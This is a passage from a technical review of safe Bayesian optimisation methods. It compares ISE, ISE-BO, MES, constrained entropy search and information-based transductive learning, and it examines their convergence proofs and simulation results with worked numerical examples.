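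The error also persists as readings accumulate. Suppose the search runs on a grid and one safe point is already clearly the best. After about ten readings there, with a noise variance of 0.01, the remaining variance is about 0.001, so another reading can give at most ½ ln 1.1 = 0.048 nats about the optimum. The noise-free formula still averages 0.70, because t measures distances in units of σ_n and doesn't change when those distances and σ_n shrink together. No ISE score can exceed 0.70, so ISE-BO would keep sampling this point indefinitely and the safe set would stop growing. With a single sample of f* at each step, the MES score fluctuates, but an ISE score of 0.353 would still exceed it in fewer than one step in five.

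Bottero and colleagues prove that the exact mutual information avoids this problem, because it is at most ½ ln(1 + σ_n²(x)/σ_ν²), which vanishes as the uncertainty at x does. The MES formula they print is for the noise-free case and can exceed this bound. Their experiments used the MES code in the BoTorch library, so the practical effect depends on how that code handles noise. In their example run, the algorithm does keep returning to expansion.

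Nguyen and colleagues correct the score by deriving the distribution of the noisy reading for a given f*. They also use the same finite set of samples in both entropy terms, because mixing an exact term with a sampled one can cause too much exploration. The corrected score has no closed form, and maximising it requires random sampling, but it consistently outperformed MES in their tests. They did not combine it with a safety constraint.

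Bottero and colleagues also caution that the comparison works best when f and s share the same scale. They do not explain why, and a change of units alone should not matter. If the engineer rescales the kernel and noise variances to match the new units, t stays the same, but the interval widths that SafeOpt compares would change.

The scale can matter when both functions share a kernel variance that suits only one of them. If f varies much less than the kernel implies, the model overestimates the differences between settings. Untried safe settings still appear as if they could be the best, so their MES scores stay high and ISE-BO uses trials on them instead of on expansion. If s varies less than the kernel implies, the model overstates the uncertainty about distant settings, which favours expansion. The kernel variances therefore affect the balance between expansion and the search for the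 best safe point, even though ISE-BO has no explicit parameter for it.

Even with accurate models and scores, a nat of information about safety may be less useful than a nat about the optimum. An engineer with three trials left gains little from learning that a distant region is probably safe, because there may be no time to search it. With a hundred trials left, the same information could lead to a much better setting, but ISE-BO would make the same choice in both cases.

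StageOpt needs no common scale, because each trial belongs to only one of its two stages. Bottero and colleagues note that ISE and MES could also run one after the other, but the engineer would then have to decide when to switch. ISE-BO avoids that decision but depends on the balance between its scores. It behaves much like MES-safe if the MES scores are too high, and like a first stage that goes on too long if the ISE scores are too high.

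### Entropy search that may break the constraint

Entropy search had been applied to constrained problems before ISE-BO, but in a setting where trials may violate the constraint. *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (Hernández-Lobato, Gelbart and colleagues, 2015) introduced PESC, which chooses trials to reduce uncertainty about the constrained optimum. When separate experiments measure the objective and the constraints, PESC can also choose which one to measure.

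Expected improvement can fail in that setting because of what Wang Lin and colleagues call a "chicken and egg" problem. An improvement has to be both feasible and good, and in an unexplored region, measuring only the objective or only the constraint can't show both. Neither measurement is expected to give an immediate improvement, so the search stays in the region already explored. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues report that information-based methods avoid this problem because they can favour a measurement that is useful only later.

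Perrone and colleagues similarly extended MES to handle constraints, calling their method constrained MES (cMES). They wanted to tune neural networks whose training can fail, for example by running out of memory. Failed runs waste resources, but the method allows them because the best settings are often at the boundary of the feasible region. It also works when the only information about the constraint is whether the run failed.

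In cMES, f* is the constrained optimum, so f(x) can't exceed it if x is feasible but can take any value if x is infeasible. Suppose the sampled optimum equals the prediction at x, f and s are independent, and readings are exact. A point that is certain to be feasible then scores 0.69 nats, and one with a 50% chance of being feasible scores 0.29. A point that is certain to be feasible but has t = 1.5 scores 0.17, so cMES would prefer the trial with a 50% chance of failure. That preference is reasonable if failure means a training run crashes, but not if a machine might break.

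Confining cMES to the safe set would not make it a good safe optimiser. At the edge of a safe set with β = 2, the first score above falls only from 0.69 to 0.62, so the method would behave almost exactly like MES-safe. The exact mutual information would include what a trial at the edge reveals about distant settings, because learning that they are feasible changes what the constrained optimum could be. The cMES approximation omits this information because it applies the condition on f* only at x itself.

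*Improved Max-value Entropy Search for Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization with Constraints* (Fernández-Sánchez, Garrido-Merchán and Hernández-Lobato, 2020) later extended constrained entropy search to several objectives by replacing the single optimal value with the Pareto frontier, the set of best trade-offs between the objectives. The method estimated the entropy more accurately than its predecessors and was much faster than other information-based methods that performed about as well. *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (2025), a survey of the field, still lists better approximations of entropy-search scores as a direction for research.

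*Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (2025) also forbids unsafe trials but does not use entropy search. It scores each point by combining a confidence bound on the objective with a barrier term based on a pessimistic estimate of each constraint. This score has a usable gradient, so an optimiser can search a continuous domain without a grid. A barrier term usually penalises points more heavily as they approach the constraint limit. This would discourage trials at the edge of the safe set, where trials under ISE-BO are expected to reveal the most about the settings beyond it.

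## Choosing the point that says most about possible optima

ISE-BO has to balance two scores, and its ISE part may expand the safe set towards settings that are clearly poor. Information-based transductive learning (ITL) uses a single score for both expansion and optimisation. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) presents ITL as a general method for learning about some points by observing others.

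### Observing one set to learn about another

ITL needs a sample set of points where the experimenter may take readings, and a target set A of points where the experimenter wants to know the function's values. The sets can overlap but don't have to. *Active Few-Shot Fine-Tuning* (Hübotter, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image classifier on a phone. The targets are the user's own photos, which have no labels, so the software has to choose its training examples from a separate labelled collection.

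At each step, ITL takes the reading with the largest mutual information

I(function values on A; reading at x),

where x must be in the sample set. The idea of choosing measurements for particular targets goes back to a 1992 paper by MacKay. He let the experimenter measure anywhere and added up the information about each target separately. ITL uses the information about all the targets jointly.

As with MES, the symmetry of mutual information simplifies the calculation. For a GP with normally distributed noise, the score is

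½ ln[(σ_n²(x) + σ_ν²)/(σ_{n,A}²(x) + σ_ν²)],

where σ_{n,A}²(x) is the variance that would remain at x for someone who knew the function exactly at every target. If c is the list of current covariances between x and the targets, and C is the table of covariances among the targets, this variance is σ_n²(x) − cᵀC⁻¹c.

In the two-reading example with the left limit at −0.8, suppose the only target is s(1.5), the constraint's value at 1.5. A reading at 1.3 has a variance of 0.153, of which 0.010 is noise. Knowing s(1.5) would reduce this variance to 0.0139, so the reading gives ½ ln(0.153/0.0139) = 1.20 nats of information about the target. For a reading at −0.8, the variance would fall only from 0.366 to 0.320, which gives 0.07 nats. The table also covers other target sets.

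| Targets | Score of a trial at −0.8 | Score of a trial at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 1.20 |
| 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 and 2.0 | 0.10 | 1.32 |
| −0.8, 1.5 and 2.0 | 1.80 | 1.32 |

For the trial at 1.3, the joint score of 1.32 is well below the sum of 1.20 and 0.60, because most of the information the reading gives about 2.0 is also information about 1.5.

In the last row, the choice switches to −0.8. Whatever the target set, a point's score is at most ½ ln(1 + σ_n²(x)/σ_ν²), the information that its reading carries about the whole function. A point that is itself a target reaches this maximum. So if the noise is the same everywhere and the most uncertain allowed point is a target, ITL picks that point, as uncertainty sampling does. Hübotter and colleagues derive the special case where every allowed point is a target.

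When ITL does differ, it may choose points outside the target set even when the targets can be measured directly. In one of Hübotter and colleagues' illustrations, the targets form a small region inside the sample set. Under the smooth RBF kernel, some of the first 25 trials are outside that region, because measurements around it help to determine the function's shape within it. Under the Laplace kernel, whose functions are continuous but not differentiable, all the trials are inside it.

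### Adding up variances instead

The same paper describes a variance-based version, VTL, which chooses the reading that leaves the smallest total variance over the targets. This amounts to maximising

the sum over all targets z of q(x, z)·σ_n²(z),

where q is the share of the variance at z that a reading at x removes, as in the ISE score. With a single target, ITL's score is −½ ln(1 − q), so the two rules make the same choice.

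VTL and ITL can disagree when there are several targets. Suppose there are ten points, all of which are targets and can be measured. Nine have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95 with one another, while the tenth is independent of them and has variance 1.1. The noise variance is 0.01. A reading at one of the nine lowers the total variance from 10.1 to 1.96, while a reading at the tenth lowers it only to 9.01, so VTL picks one of the nine. ITL picks the tenth, which gives 2.35 nats compared with 2.31 for any of the nine, because it treats the nine as almost a single unknown. Hübotter and colleagues use a similar example to show that MacKay's sum also favours the correlated group.

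VTL's preference suits safe exploration because the confidence test depends on each point's own standard deviation. A reading that brings nine settings closer to certification is more useful than one that gives more precise knowledge of a single setting. But a total that includes variances of both f and s depends on their units. SafeOpt has the same problem, and ITL avoids it.

### The targets for safe optimisation

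To make ITL a safe optimiser, Hübotter and colleagues let it observe only in the safe set and take as targets all the points that could still be the best safe setting. Write l and u for the lower and upper confidence bounds. Besides the safe set S_n, ITL uses an optimistic set, as GoOSE does, which here contains every point with u_s(x) ≥ 0. The target set is

A_n = {x in the optimistic set : u_f(x) ≥ the highest l_f in S_n}.

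A_n therefore excludes a point only if it is almost certainly unsafe or some certified setting is almost certainly better. SafeOpt's potential maximisers satisfy the same condition on f but must already be in the safe set. ITL also targets uncertified points, which raises the score of trials near the edge of the safe set and so favours expanding it. Targets inside the set raise the score of trials around them. As long as the confidence intervals are right, the true safe optimum is among the targets.

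In the two-reading example with f = s and β = 2, the highest lower bound is 1.78, so the targets are the points from −0.8 to 0.65 and everything to the right of 1.77. The edge of the safe set at 1.32 is not a target, because its value is almost certainly lower than the seed's, but ITL may still run a trial there. ITL first chooses −0.8, which is both a target and the most uncertain safe point. If the reading matches the prediction of 1.46, the upper bound there falls to 1.65 and −0.8 stops being a target. ITL then runs the next trial at the right-hand edge, because a reading there gives information about the targets beyond it, and so switches from optimisation to expansion without comparing two scores.

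VTL would start on the right, because a trial at 1.3 lowers the targets' total variance by 4.6 and one at −0.8 lowers it by 1.4. These figures assume a grid spacing of 0.1 and a domain that ends at 3.

When f and s are separate functions and the model treats them as independent, the information a trial gives about f can be added to the information it gives about s, so an engineer can score the trial by the sum. Readings of f then affect where the safe set expands. If they show that every setting to the right of 1 is worse than a setting already certified as safe, those settings are no longer targets, and a trial at 1.32 scores only for what it reveals about the remaining targets on the left. ISE would still choose 1.32. Hübotter and colleagues likewise criticise ISE-BO for expanding in all directions, "even those that are known to be suboptimal". Bottero and colleagues describe ITL as parallel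 independent work on a more general problem and agree that this choice of sets makes it a safe optimiser.

ITL gains more from this when the bounds on f rule out more settings. With the theoretical multiplier of 6.72 from the one-reading example, the intervals in the two-reading example would be so wide that every setting would be a target, and ITL would be the same as uncertainty sampling. A large β therefore makes ITL less selective as well as shrinking the safe set.

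Some targets also remain indefinitely, because just outside the true safe region there are usually settings whose safety no permitted reading can settle. Nobody may try these settings, so their performance stays uncertain too. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge this in a two-dimensional illustration, where the safe region is an island and the objective is highest towards the north-east. The potential optima form a ring around the island, so ITL spreads its trials fairly evenly, much as SafeOpt does.

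### Drawing the targets at random

A second version of ITL gives more weight to points that are more likely to be optimal. At each step, the computer uses Thompson sampling to choose its targets: it draws a random objective and a random constraint from the model, then finds the best point that is safe under the drawn constraint. It does this K times, and the resulting K points are the targets for that step. A setting that is probably the optimum appears often among them, while one that only just meets the condition for A_n hardly ever does. In the island illustration, this version concentrates its trials where the objective is likely to be high.

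Hübotter and colleagues describe this version as analogous to MES, and elsewhere they call MES a special case of ITL with random targets. "Analogous" is more accurate, because MES conditions on the optimum's value f*, which sets an upper limit on the objective everywhere, whereas ITL conditions on the function values at the sampled locations, which are informative only about points correlated with them. ITL's score also includes the observation noise exactly, but the MES formula in ISE-BO leaves it out. The sampled optimum can be outside the safe set, so ITL can favour expanding the safe set in cases where MES-safe gets stuck.

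The sampled optimum can also be so far outside the safe set that no safe reading can yet provide information about it. Suppose f = s and the domain in the running example continues for another 50 length-scales to the right. In roughly two thirds of the draws, the function would rise above 2 somewhere in that stretch, so the sampled optimum would often be there. With only one or two draws per step, the scores could be close to zero for every safe point. More draws would help, as would a prior mean below the safety threshold, which makes distant points less likely to be safe in the draws.

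### ITL and ISE compared

For a single target, ITL's score depends only on q, whereas ISE's also depends on R, the predicted constraint value divided by its standard deviation. If a reading removes 90% of the variance at z, its ITL score is 1.15 nats whatever the prediction. Its ISE score is 0.465 nats when z is 50% likely to be safe and 0.008 nats when R is 3 or −3. ITL uses the values of the readings only to decide which points are targets. With β = 2, a setting that could be the optimum counts fully as a target if it has a 3% probability of being safe, but not at all if that probability is below 2.3%. ISE's score instead falls gradually as R moves away from 0.

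Both rules account for noise. Candidates A and B from the ISE section had the same correlation with z but different noise. ITL's scores are 0.29 nats for A and 0.09 nats for B, so it also selects A.

ISE scores each trial by its single best z, whereas ITL scores it by all the targets together. This only partly removes ISE's bias towards trials that are very informative about a few settings. ITL's score cannot exceed the information in one reading, however many targets there are, so a hundred similar targets may raise the score little above what one of them would give. In the earlier choice between trial C, which removed 60% of the variance at 10 undecided points, and trial D, which removed 50% at 100, VTL would clearly favour D if the points had equal variances. ITL could favour either, depending on the correlations among the targets and the precision of the two readings.

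The rules also differ in how they find the points to learn about. ISE searches the whole domain for z without using β or f, so it cannot favour promising directions. ITL recomputes its targets, A_n, from the confidence bounds after every trial, so a badly chosen β can distort the targets as well as the safety test. If the intervals for f are too narrow, A_n may exclude the true optimum, and ITL then will not specifically explore towards it.

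ITL's definition assumes finite sets. The number of operations per step grows with the cube of the number of targets, because ITL inverts their covariance matrix. That is roughly 8 billion operations for 2,000 targets and a trillion for 10,000. The matrix is also nearly singular when the targets form a fine grid and the kernel is smooth. In their neural-network experiments, Hübotter and colleagues stabilise the inversion by using noisy target values instead of exact ones. For a continuous domain, they suggest a grid or a fresh random sample of targets at each step. ISE needs neither a grid nor a sample, because it handles only one pair (x, z) at a time.

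### Precise knowledge of settings that are clearly safe

Because ITL measures information about function values, it can use trials to learn details of the constraint that don't affect any decision. Suppose f and s are unrelated and two settings are possible optima. At the first, the predicted constraint value is 3 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so it is almost certainly safe. The second has even odds of being safe. One trial would remove 90% of the constraint's variance at the first setting, and a different trial would remove 80% at the second.

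| | Trial about the clearly safe setting | Trial about the undecided setting |
|---|---|---|
| ITL score for the constraint | 1.15 nats | 0.80 nats |
| ISE score | practically 0 | 0.37 nats |

If the two trials give equal information about f, ITL picks the first. But the engineer may use that setting whether its margin is 2.5 or 3.5, and its performance is the same either way. Only the second trial could change which settings are allowed.

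The precision is useful when f = s, because the exact value of the constraint then determines which setting is best. It can also help when f and s are correlated in the model, or when the engineer wants to know the margin itself. Otherwise, a simple remedy is to target the objective's values at all possible optima, but the constraint's values only at the possible optima that are not yet certified. Hübotter and colleagues already use a similar set for pure exploration, made up of all uncertified points that might be safe. Even then, precision about an uncertified setting would count for more in ITL than in ISE, because a more exact value increases ITL's information gain even where it is already fairly clear whether the setting is safe.

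## What the convergence proofs guarantee

A method that never runs an unsafe trial is still of little use if it always stays close to the seed. Convergence proofs address this risk by showing that, with enough trials, the method certifies a region called the reachable safe set. Proofs for optimisers also show that the method learns about the best setting in that region. The usefulness of these guarantees depends on how the proof defines the region and how many trials it requires.

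### Two definitions of the reachable safe set

SafeOpt's definition uses the Lipschitz constant L. If an engineer knew the constraint to within ε at every point of a set S, she could certify any x for which some x′ in S satisfies

s(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ 0.

She starts from the seed, adds all such points, and repeats the step until no new points qualify. The result is the reachable safe set. Sui and colleagues define it the same way for StageOpt. With several constraints, a point has to pass the test for each one.

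Suppose s(x) = 2 − x, the seed is at 0, the domain extends to the right, ε is 0.1 and the grid points are 0.5 apart. Every setting up to 2 is safe. With L = 1, the correct value, the reachable safe set extends to 1.5. With L = 2 it extends only to 1, and with L = 4 it contains only the seed. Without a grid, the set would extend towards 1.9 in all three cases, but in smaller steps when L is larger. The set doesn't depend on the readings the algorithm receives, so anyone who knows s can work it out.

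ISE does not use a Lipschitz constant L. The GP alone determines what a measurement at one setting implies about other settings, so the points ISE certifies as safe depend on the particular run. Bottero and colleagues (2022) wrote that this makes convergence hard to define for ISE, and they left a convergence result like SafeOpt's for future work.

In their 2024 paper, Bottero and colleagues avoid the problem by considering every possible run. They condition the engineer's GP on every possible data set and keep each resulting model if its confidence intervals contain the true constraint at every step and if, on the set S, the final intervals extend at most ε to either side of the mean. The next set consists of the points that all of these models certify as safe. Repeating this step from the seed gives the reachable safe set.

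In the one-observation example, let the true value at the seed be 2, with β = 2 and ε = 0.2. Models based on a single reading of 1.82 or 2.22 at the seed can both qualify. The lower reading certifies points up to 0.77, and the higher one certifies points up to 0.89. If both models qualify, the first step can't add anything beyond 0.77, and models based on more readings may exclude more points. Working out the whole reachable safe set would mean checking infinitely many data sets, so it is hard to compute or picture, even for someone who knows s exactly. The set also depends on the kernel and β, so two engineers who model the same machine differently have different reachable safe sets.

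### StageOpt's bound on the number of trials

StageOpt expands the safe set in the same way as SafeOpt, and Sui and colleagues prove how many trials this takes at most. They assume a valid norm bound B, a valid L and a finite domain. With one constraint, the expansion is complete after the first t that satisfies

t/(β_t²γ_t) ≥ C(m + 1)/ε², with C = 8/ln(1 + 1/σ_ν²),

where m is the number of points that the engineer could reach with perfect knowledge (ε = 0). This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, jointly with the safety of every trial.

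The proof divides the run into periods during which the safe set doesn't grow. Within a period, StageOpt keeps measuring the expander with the widest interval, and after k trials that width is at most √(Cβ²γ/k). Once the width falls below ε, either the next trial enlarges the safe set or the algorithm has already certified everything reachable. The run has at most m + 1 such periods, which explains the factor of m + 1 in the bound.

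A second theorem, for the optimisation stage, bounds the number of further trials StageOpt needs to find a setting within a chosen tolerance of the best one in the expanded region.

Both results are finite-time guarantees, so an engineer can calculate the bounds, but they are large. For 100 reachable points, a noise variance of 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the first bound is about 96,000 trials, even with β held at 3 and an information capacity of only 10 nats. In their simulations, Sui and colleagues ran 100 trials on a grid of 625 points, and StageOpt quickly identified the reachable region in most cases. A finer grid also raises the bound, even though the machine is the same, because m is the number of grid points.

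### ISE when the safe set stops growing

The 2022 theorem for ISE is weaker. It assumes that the safe set stops growing after some trial, and that from then on the predicted means inside it stay between −M and M. Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0, the variance at every point of the safe set falls below ε after finitely many further trials. The theorem doesn't show that the set ever stops growing, or how large it is if it does. On a continuous domain, the set could keep expanding by ever smaller amounts.

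Bottero and colleagues still interpret the result as an exploration guarantee. It means that ISE cannot leave part of the safe set uncertain forever if learning more about that part would have allowed the set to expand.

The 2024 paper states the core of the proof as a general lemma about any acquisition function α. Let v_n be the largest variance in the safe set after n trials. The argument has four steps:

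1. The score of the chosen point is at most a constant C_0 times the variance there.
2. The score of the chosen point is at least g(v_n), where g is some increasing function.
3. While the safe set doesn't grow, v_n can't rise. After N trials, every score so far was therefore at least g(v_N), so N·g(v_N) is at most C_0 times the sum of the variances at the chosen points.
4. That sum can't grow as fast as N. A trial at variance σ² gives ½ ln(1 + σ²/σ_ν²) nats, and N trials together can't give more than γ_N. If no variance exceeds 1, the sum is at most 2γ_N/ln(1 + 1/σ_ν²).

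Putting these together,

g(v_N) ≤ (2C_0/ln(1 + 1/σ_ν²)) · γ_N/N.

For common kernels, γ_N grows more slowly than N, so the right-hand side, and therefore v_N, tends to zero. Both papers omit the factor of 2 from the constant, which affects the number of trials but not the convergence.

ISE meets both conditions. Its score is at most ln 2 · σ_n²(x)/σ_ν², because a reading gives little information where the model is already nearly certain. The lower bound holds because ISE picks the pair (x, z) with the highest score, and z can be any point, including x itself. The chosen score is therefore at least the score for taking a reading at the most uncertain safe point to learn whether that same point is safe. That score is positive as long as the predicted mean there is finite and the variance isn't zero, because some doubt about the point's safety remains. This argument would fail if z had to lie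 outside the safe set.

### From a fixed safe set to the reachable one

The first theorem of the 2024 paper drops the assumption that the safe set stops growing, but only for finite domains. Let N_S be the number of settings that are truly safe, and let N_ε be the number of trials ISE needs to bring β_nσ_n below ε throughout a safe set that isn't growing. After N_S·N_ε trials, ISE has certified the whole reachable safe set with probability at least 1 − δ.

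During any N_ε trials, the safe set either gains a point or stays the same. It can gain at most N_S points. If it stays the same, the model's intervals extend at most ε to either side throughout the safe set, so the model is now one of those in the definition. The reachable set contains only points that all of those models certify, so this model certifies them too. This last step follows largely from how ISE's reachable set is defined, which is in terms of the same kind of model that the algorithm uses. SafeOpt's proof uses a reachable set defined only by the true constraint and L.

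The proof appendix of the 2024 preprint has the heading "Not polished", and some details need correcting. The printed condition for N_ε multiplies β by the variance when it should use the standard deviation. With β = 2 and ε = 0.2, for example, a variance of 0.1 would satisfy the condition. The standard deviation is then 0.32, so the interval extends 0.63 to either side instead of 0.2. Using the standard deviation corrects this but increases the number of trials.

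A more serious gap is that N_ε may not exist when β_n grows. It always exists for a constant β, but the formula that makes the whole run safe with probability 1 − δ has β_n growing with the number of readings. The appendix bounds the predicted means by 2β_n, and the lower bound on the ISE score then contains a factor that shrinks at least as fast as exp(−1.84β_n³/ε). On a finite domain γ_n grows like ln n, so β_n grows like √(ln n), and this factor eventually shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. The condition for N_ε therefore fails at large n. Whether it holds at some smaller n depends on the noise and the norm bound. Bottero and colleagues support the existence of N_ε with a plot of one example, which doesn't show that it exists for other constants. ISE may well converge in these cases too, but the argument as written doesn't prove it.

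### Uncertainty sampling passes the same test

The lemma applies easily to uncertainty sampling. If the score is the variance, C_0 is 1 and g(v) is v, because the method chooses the point with the largest variance. Uncertainty sampling inside the safe set therefore also certifies the whole reachable safe set on a finite domain. Bottero and colleagues used uncertainty sampling to work out which region was reachable in an experiment for the 2022 paper.

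The proof also covers much worse selection rules. Suppose a programming error doubles the score of every point in the left half of the domain. The chosen score is still at least the largest variance and at most twice the variance at the chosen point, so the variance still vanishes and the bound only doubles. The theorem therefore shows that ISE won't neglect any part of the safe set forever, but not that it is faster than uncertainty sampling.

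The lemma's bounds in fact favour uncertainty sampling, and by a wide margin. For ISE, the function g is

b(v) = ln 2 · exp(−0.459M²/v) · [1 − √(σ_ν²/(0.918v + σ_ν²))].

To guarantee a variance of at most ε, the bound for ISE needs γ_N/N to be smaller than the bound for uncertainty sampling does, by a factor of

ε ln 2/(σ_ν² b(ε)).

With M = 1 and ε = σ_ν² = 0.05, this factor is about 35,000. The table shows how it changes with M when the other values are fixed.

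| Bound M on the predicted mean | Distance from the safety threshold, in standard deviations | Factor by which γ_N/N must be smaller for ISE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 36 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 35,000 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 4 | 17.9 | 2 × 10⁶⁴ |

The last row corresponds to the general bound of 2β_n on the predictions, with β = 2.

These figures come from worst-case bounds, and actual behaviour can be very different. Suppose the domain consists of ten settings, all known to be safe, with unrelated constraint values. Each has a prior variance of 1, and the noise variance is 0.05. One reading lowers a setting's variance to 0.048, so ten trials, one at each setting, bring every variance below 0.05. Uncertainty sampling runs exactly those ten trials. ISE does too, because an untried setting scores 0.54 nats and one with a reading scores at most 0.19. But the lemma guarantees this result only after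 about 450 trials for uncertainty sampling and, with M = 1, about 42 million for ISE.

The large factor does reflect a real feature of ISE, which gives little weight to uncertainty about settings that are clearly safe. A setting with a predicted mean of 1 and a variance of 0.05 is 4.5 standard deviations above the threshold. A reading there scores only 0.00004 nats for what it reveals about that setting's own safety. A reading at the edge of the safe set scores more if it removes just over 0.01% of the variance at some setting with even odds of being safe. ISE may therefore go a very long time without taking a reading at the clearly safe setting. That is sensible for an engineer who wants a map of the safe region, but it counts as slow progress in the lemma, where progress is measured by the largest variance anywhere in the safe set.

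A proof of ISE's advantage would need a different measure, such as the number of trials until the reachable set is certified, and a lower bound on that measure for uncertainty sampling. Neither paper gives such a proof. Both papers also assume equal noise everywhere, so their theorems don't cover noise that varies from place to place, where ISE has the clearest theoretical advantage. Bottero and colleagues state that the results extend to such noise, but an extension of the same lemma would again apply to both ISE and uncertainty sampling.

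### The second theorem for ISE-BO

The simplest way to extend the exploration result to optimisation is to run ISE until it has certified the reachable set and then run MES inside that set. Wang and Jegelka had already shown that, on a fixed domain, the simple regret of MES goes to zero with a single suitable sample of the optimum's value.

ISE-BO has no such switch, so the second theorem of the 2024 paper covers both scores together. It again assumes a finite domain, and guarantees that the best reachable setting enters the safe set within N_S·N_ε trials and that the standard deviation there is at most ε after another N_ε trials. N_ε has a different value here than for ISE alone.

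This theorem covers a modified version of ISE-BO that replaces the MES score with 1/t², where t = (φ − μ_n(x))/σ_n(x) and φ is a single sample of the optimum's value. MES alone would pick the same point with either score, the one with the smallest t, but ISE-BO compares the score with that of ISE, so its size affects the choice. The substitute is about 3 times the MES score at t = 1 (1 against 0.317) and about 14 times at t = 3 (0.111 against 0.008). The modified rule therefore chooses optimisation over expansion more often than ISE-BO does.

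The theorem also keeps the sampled optimum φ fixed for the whole run and requires it to exceed every predicted mean in the safe set, whereas ISE-BO resamples the optimum as the model changes. The proof further requires that φ exceed 2β. With β = 2 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the assumed optimum would have to lie more than four standard deviations above the prior mean. If β_n grows without bound, any fixed φ eventually violates this condition.

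These conditions keep φ well away from the predictions, so the substitute score goes to zero with the variance, as the lemma requires. The score from the noise-free MES formula doesn't always do so, and the ten-readings example for ISE-BO showed that it can stay near 0.70 at a point where the model has almost no uncertainty left. The theorem doesn't rule out this failure when the algorithm uses the printed MES formula.

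### ITL and the uncertainty that no safe trial can remove

Hübotter and colleagues prove a different kind of guarantee for ITL, assuming that f and s have finite RKHS norms and that the noise is sub-Gaussian. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, and after some number n* of trials the simple regret stays below ε. The regret compares the method's recommendation, which is the safe point with the highest lower confidence bound on f, with the best setting in the largest region that any safe method could explore. The theorem gives no formula for n*. Unlike the ISE theorems on the reachable set, it extends to continuous domains, according to the paper.

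The proof separates the variance at a target into a part that trials at allowed points can reduce and an irreducible part, which would remain even if we knew the function exactly at every allowed point. In the running example, knowing s(0) exactly leaves a variance of 0.63 at x = 1. Knowing s(0.5) as well reduces it to 0.087, a standard deviation of 0.29. With β = 2, trials at these two points alone cannot certify x = 1, however many we run, unless the predicted mean at x = 1 is at least 0.59. Trials at newly certified points in between could lower that threshold.

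The reducible part shrinks with more trials. For any target x, Hübotter and colleagues prove that

σ_n²(x) ≤ irreducible variance + C·γ_{A,S}(n)/√n,

where γ_{A,S}(n) is the most that n readings at allowed points can reveal about the function values on the target set. For targets that are themselves allowed points, the irreducible part is zero and the bound improves to a constant times γ_{A,S}(n)/n, the same form as for uncertainty sampling. A companion theorem turns these variances into limits on the prediction error for a fixed function, which the safety proof then uses for points outside the safe set.

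The bound assumes diminishing returns, meaning that earlier readings never make a later one more informative about the targets. This holds exactly when every allowed point is a target. In safe optimisation many allowed points are not targets, so the assumption can fail. In the running example with x = 1 as the only target, a reading at −1 gives 0.009 nats about s(1) if taken first but 0.068 nats after the reading at 0, because the reading at 0 strengthens the correlation between the two sides. Hübotter and colleagues handle such cases with a weaker, approximate form of the assumption. Their theorem on safe optimisation assumes that the reducible part converges to zero.

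Unlike the ISE bounds, ITL's bound depends on the choice of targets. A smaller target set can make γ_{A,S}(n) much smaller than the capacity for the whole domain, which lowers the bound on the variance. Hübotter and colleagues take this as an indication that directed sampling can need fewer trials. It doesn't prove this, because another method may perform much better than its own bound guarantees. In safe optimisation, the target set starts out large because almost any setting could be the optimum, so the bound offers little improvement until the readings have ruled some settings out.

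## Measured comparisons between the rules

Bottero et al. and Hübotter et al. each tested their own rules in simulation, on problems they chose. Where the noise was the same everywhere, ISE and ISE-BO mostly matched the best uncertainty-based method in the comparison. They led most clearly where the noise varied from place to place.

### Random functions drawn from the model

The simplest test draws the unknown function from the same Gaussian process that the algorithm uses, so the model is correct by construction. In 2022, Bottero and colleagues drew 100 constraint functions on a square with sides of length 5. The RBF kernel had a length-scale of 0.1 and a variance of 150, and the noise variance was 0.05. Each method started at the centre of the square and ran 100 trials per function with β = 2. They measured success by the share of the square that each method certified as safe.

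ISE did at least as well as StageOpt's expansion stage at every tested value of the Lipschitz constant L. It did no better than the GP-based expander test of Berkenkamp and colleagues, which picks the most uncertain of the safe points where an optimistic measurement would enlarge the safe set. All the methods used the same safety test, so they differed only in how they chose trials.

StageOpt's performance depended heavily on L, although L = 0 and L = 1 gave the same curve. With L = 0, every safe point counts as an expander, so StageOpt's first stage becomes plain uncertainty sampling. ISE therefore also did at least as well as uncertainty sampling. But ISE tied with the expander test, which suggests that its lead over badly tuned versions of StageOpt came largely from not needing L, and less from measuring information.

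The tie is to be expected, because the most uncertain safe points are usually also good places to expand from when the safe set has not reached the edge of the domain. In the two-reading example, uncertainty sampling wasted a trial at −0.8, where the safe set had already reached the edge. The square in this test is 50 length-scales wide, so a safe set that starts at the centre is unlikely to reach the sides within 100 trials. A reading one prior standard deviation above the threshold certifies a circle with a radius of about 0.047, which is 0.03% of the square, so even 100 such circles side by side would cover less than 3%.

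A method can grow its safe region quickly at first and still miss part of the reachable region, so Bottero and colleagues repeated the test with a length-scale of 1.6, which makes the square only about three length-scales wide. ISE and StageOpt-style exploration eventually certified the same region.

The 2024 paper adds an objective. It uses 50 random problems on a square with sides of length 2, with a length-scale of 0.3, a variance of 30, and again 100 trials per run. It measures simple regret relative to the best reachable safe setting. The comparison methods are SafeOpt with the GP safety test, MES-safe, and ordinary MES, which could run unsafe trials.

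When one function served as both f and s, ISE-BO, SafeOpt and MES-safe all performed about equally well. When f and s were independent, ISE-BO and SafeOpt still performed about as well as each other, but MES-safe did very poorly. Bottero and colleagues explain that when f = s, the optimum often seems likely to lie near the edge of the safe set, so MES-safe expands the set by accident. It loses this advantage when the functions are independent.

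Ordinary MES reached a negative regret, because it found optima outside the region that a safe method can reach.

This comparison leaves out StageOpt and GoOSE, which had both found good settings faster than SafeOpt in their own designers' tests. It also gives f and s the same scale, which suits both ISE-BO and SafeOpt. A test with mismatched scales, like the one Sui and colleagues used for StageOpt, would be harder for both methods.

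### How often the trials were unsafe

| Test | Method | Share of trials that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random constraints (2022) | ISE, and StageOpt with several values of L | 0.01% to 0.05% |
| 50 random problems (2024) | ISE-BO | 0.1% |
| 50 random problems (2024) | SafeOpt, L = 0.01 and L = 1 | 0.1% |
| 50 random problems (2024) | MES-safe | 0.4% |
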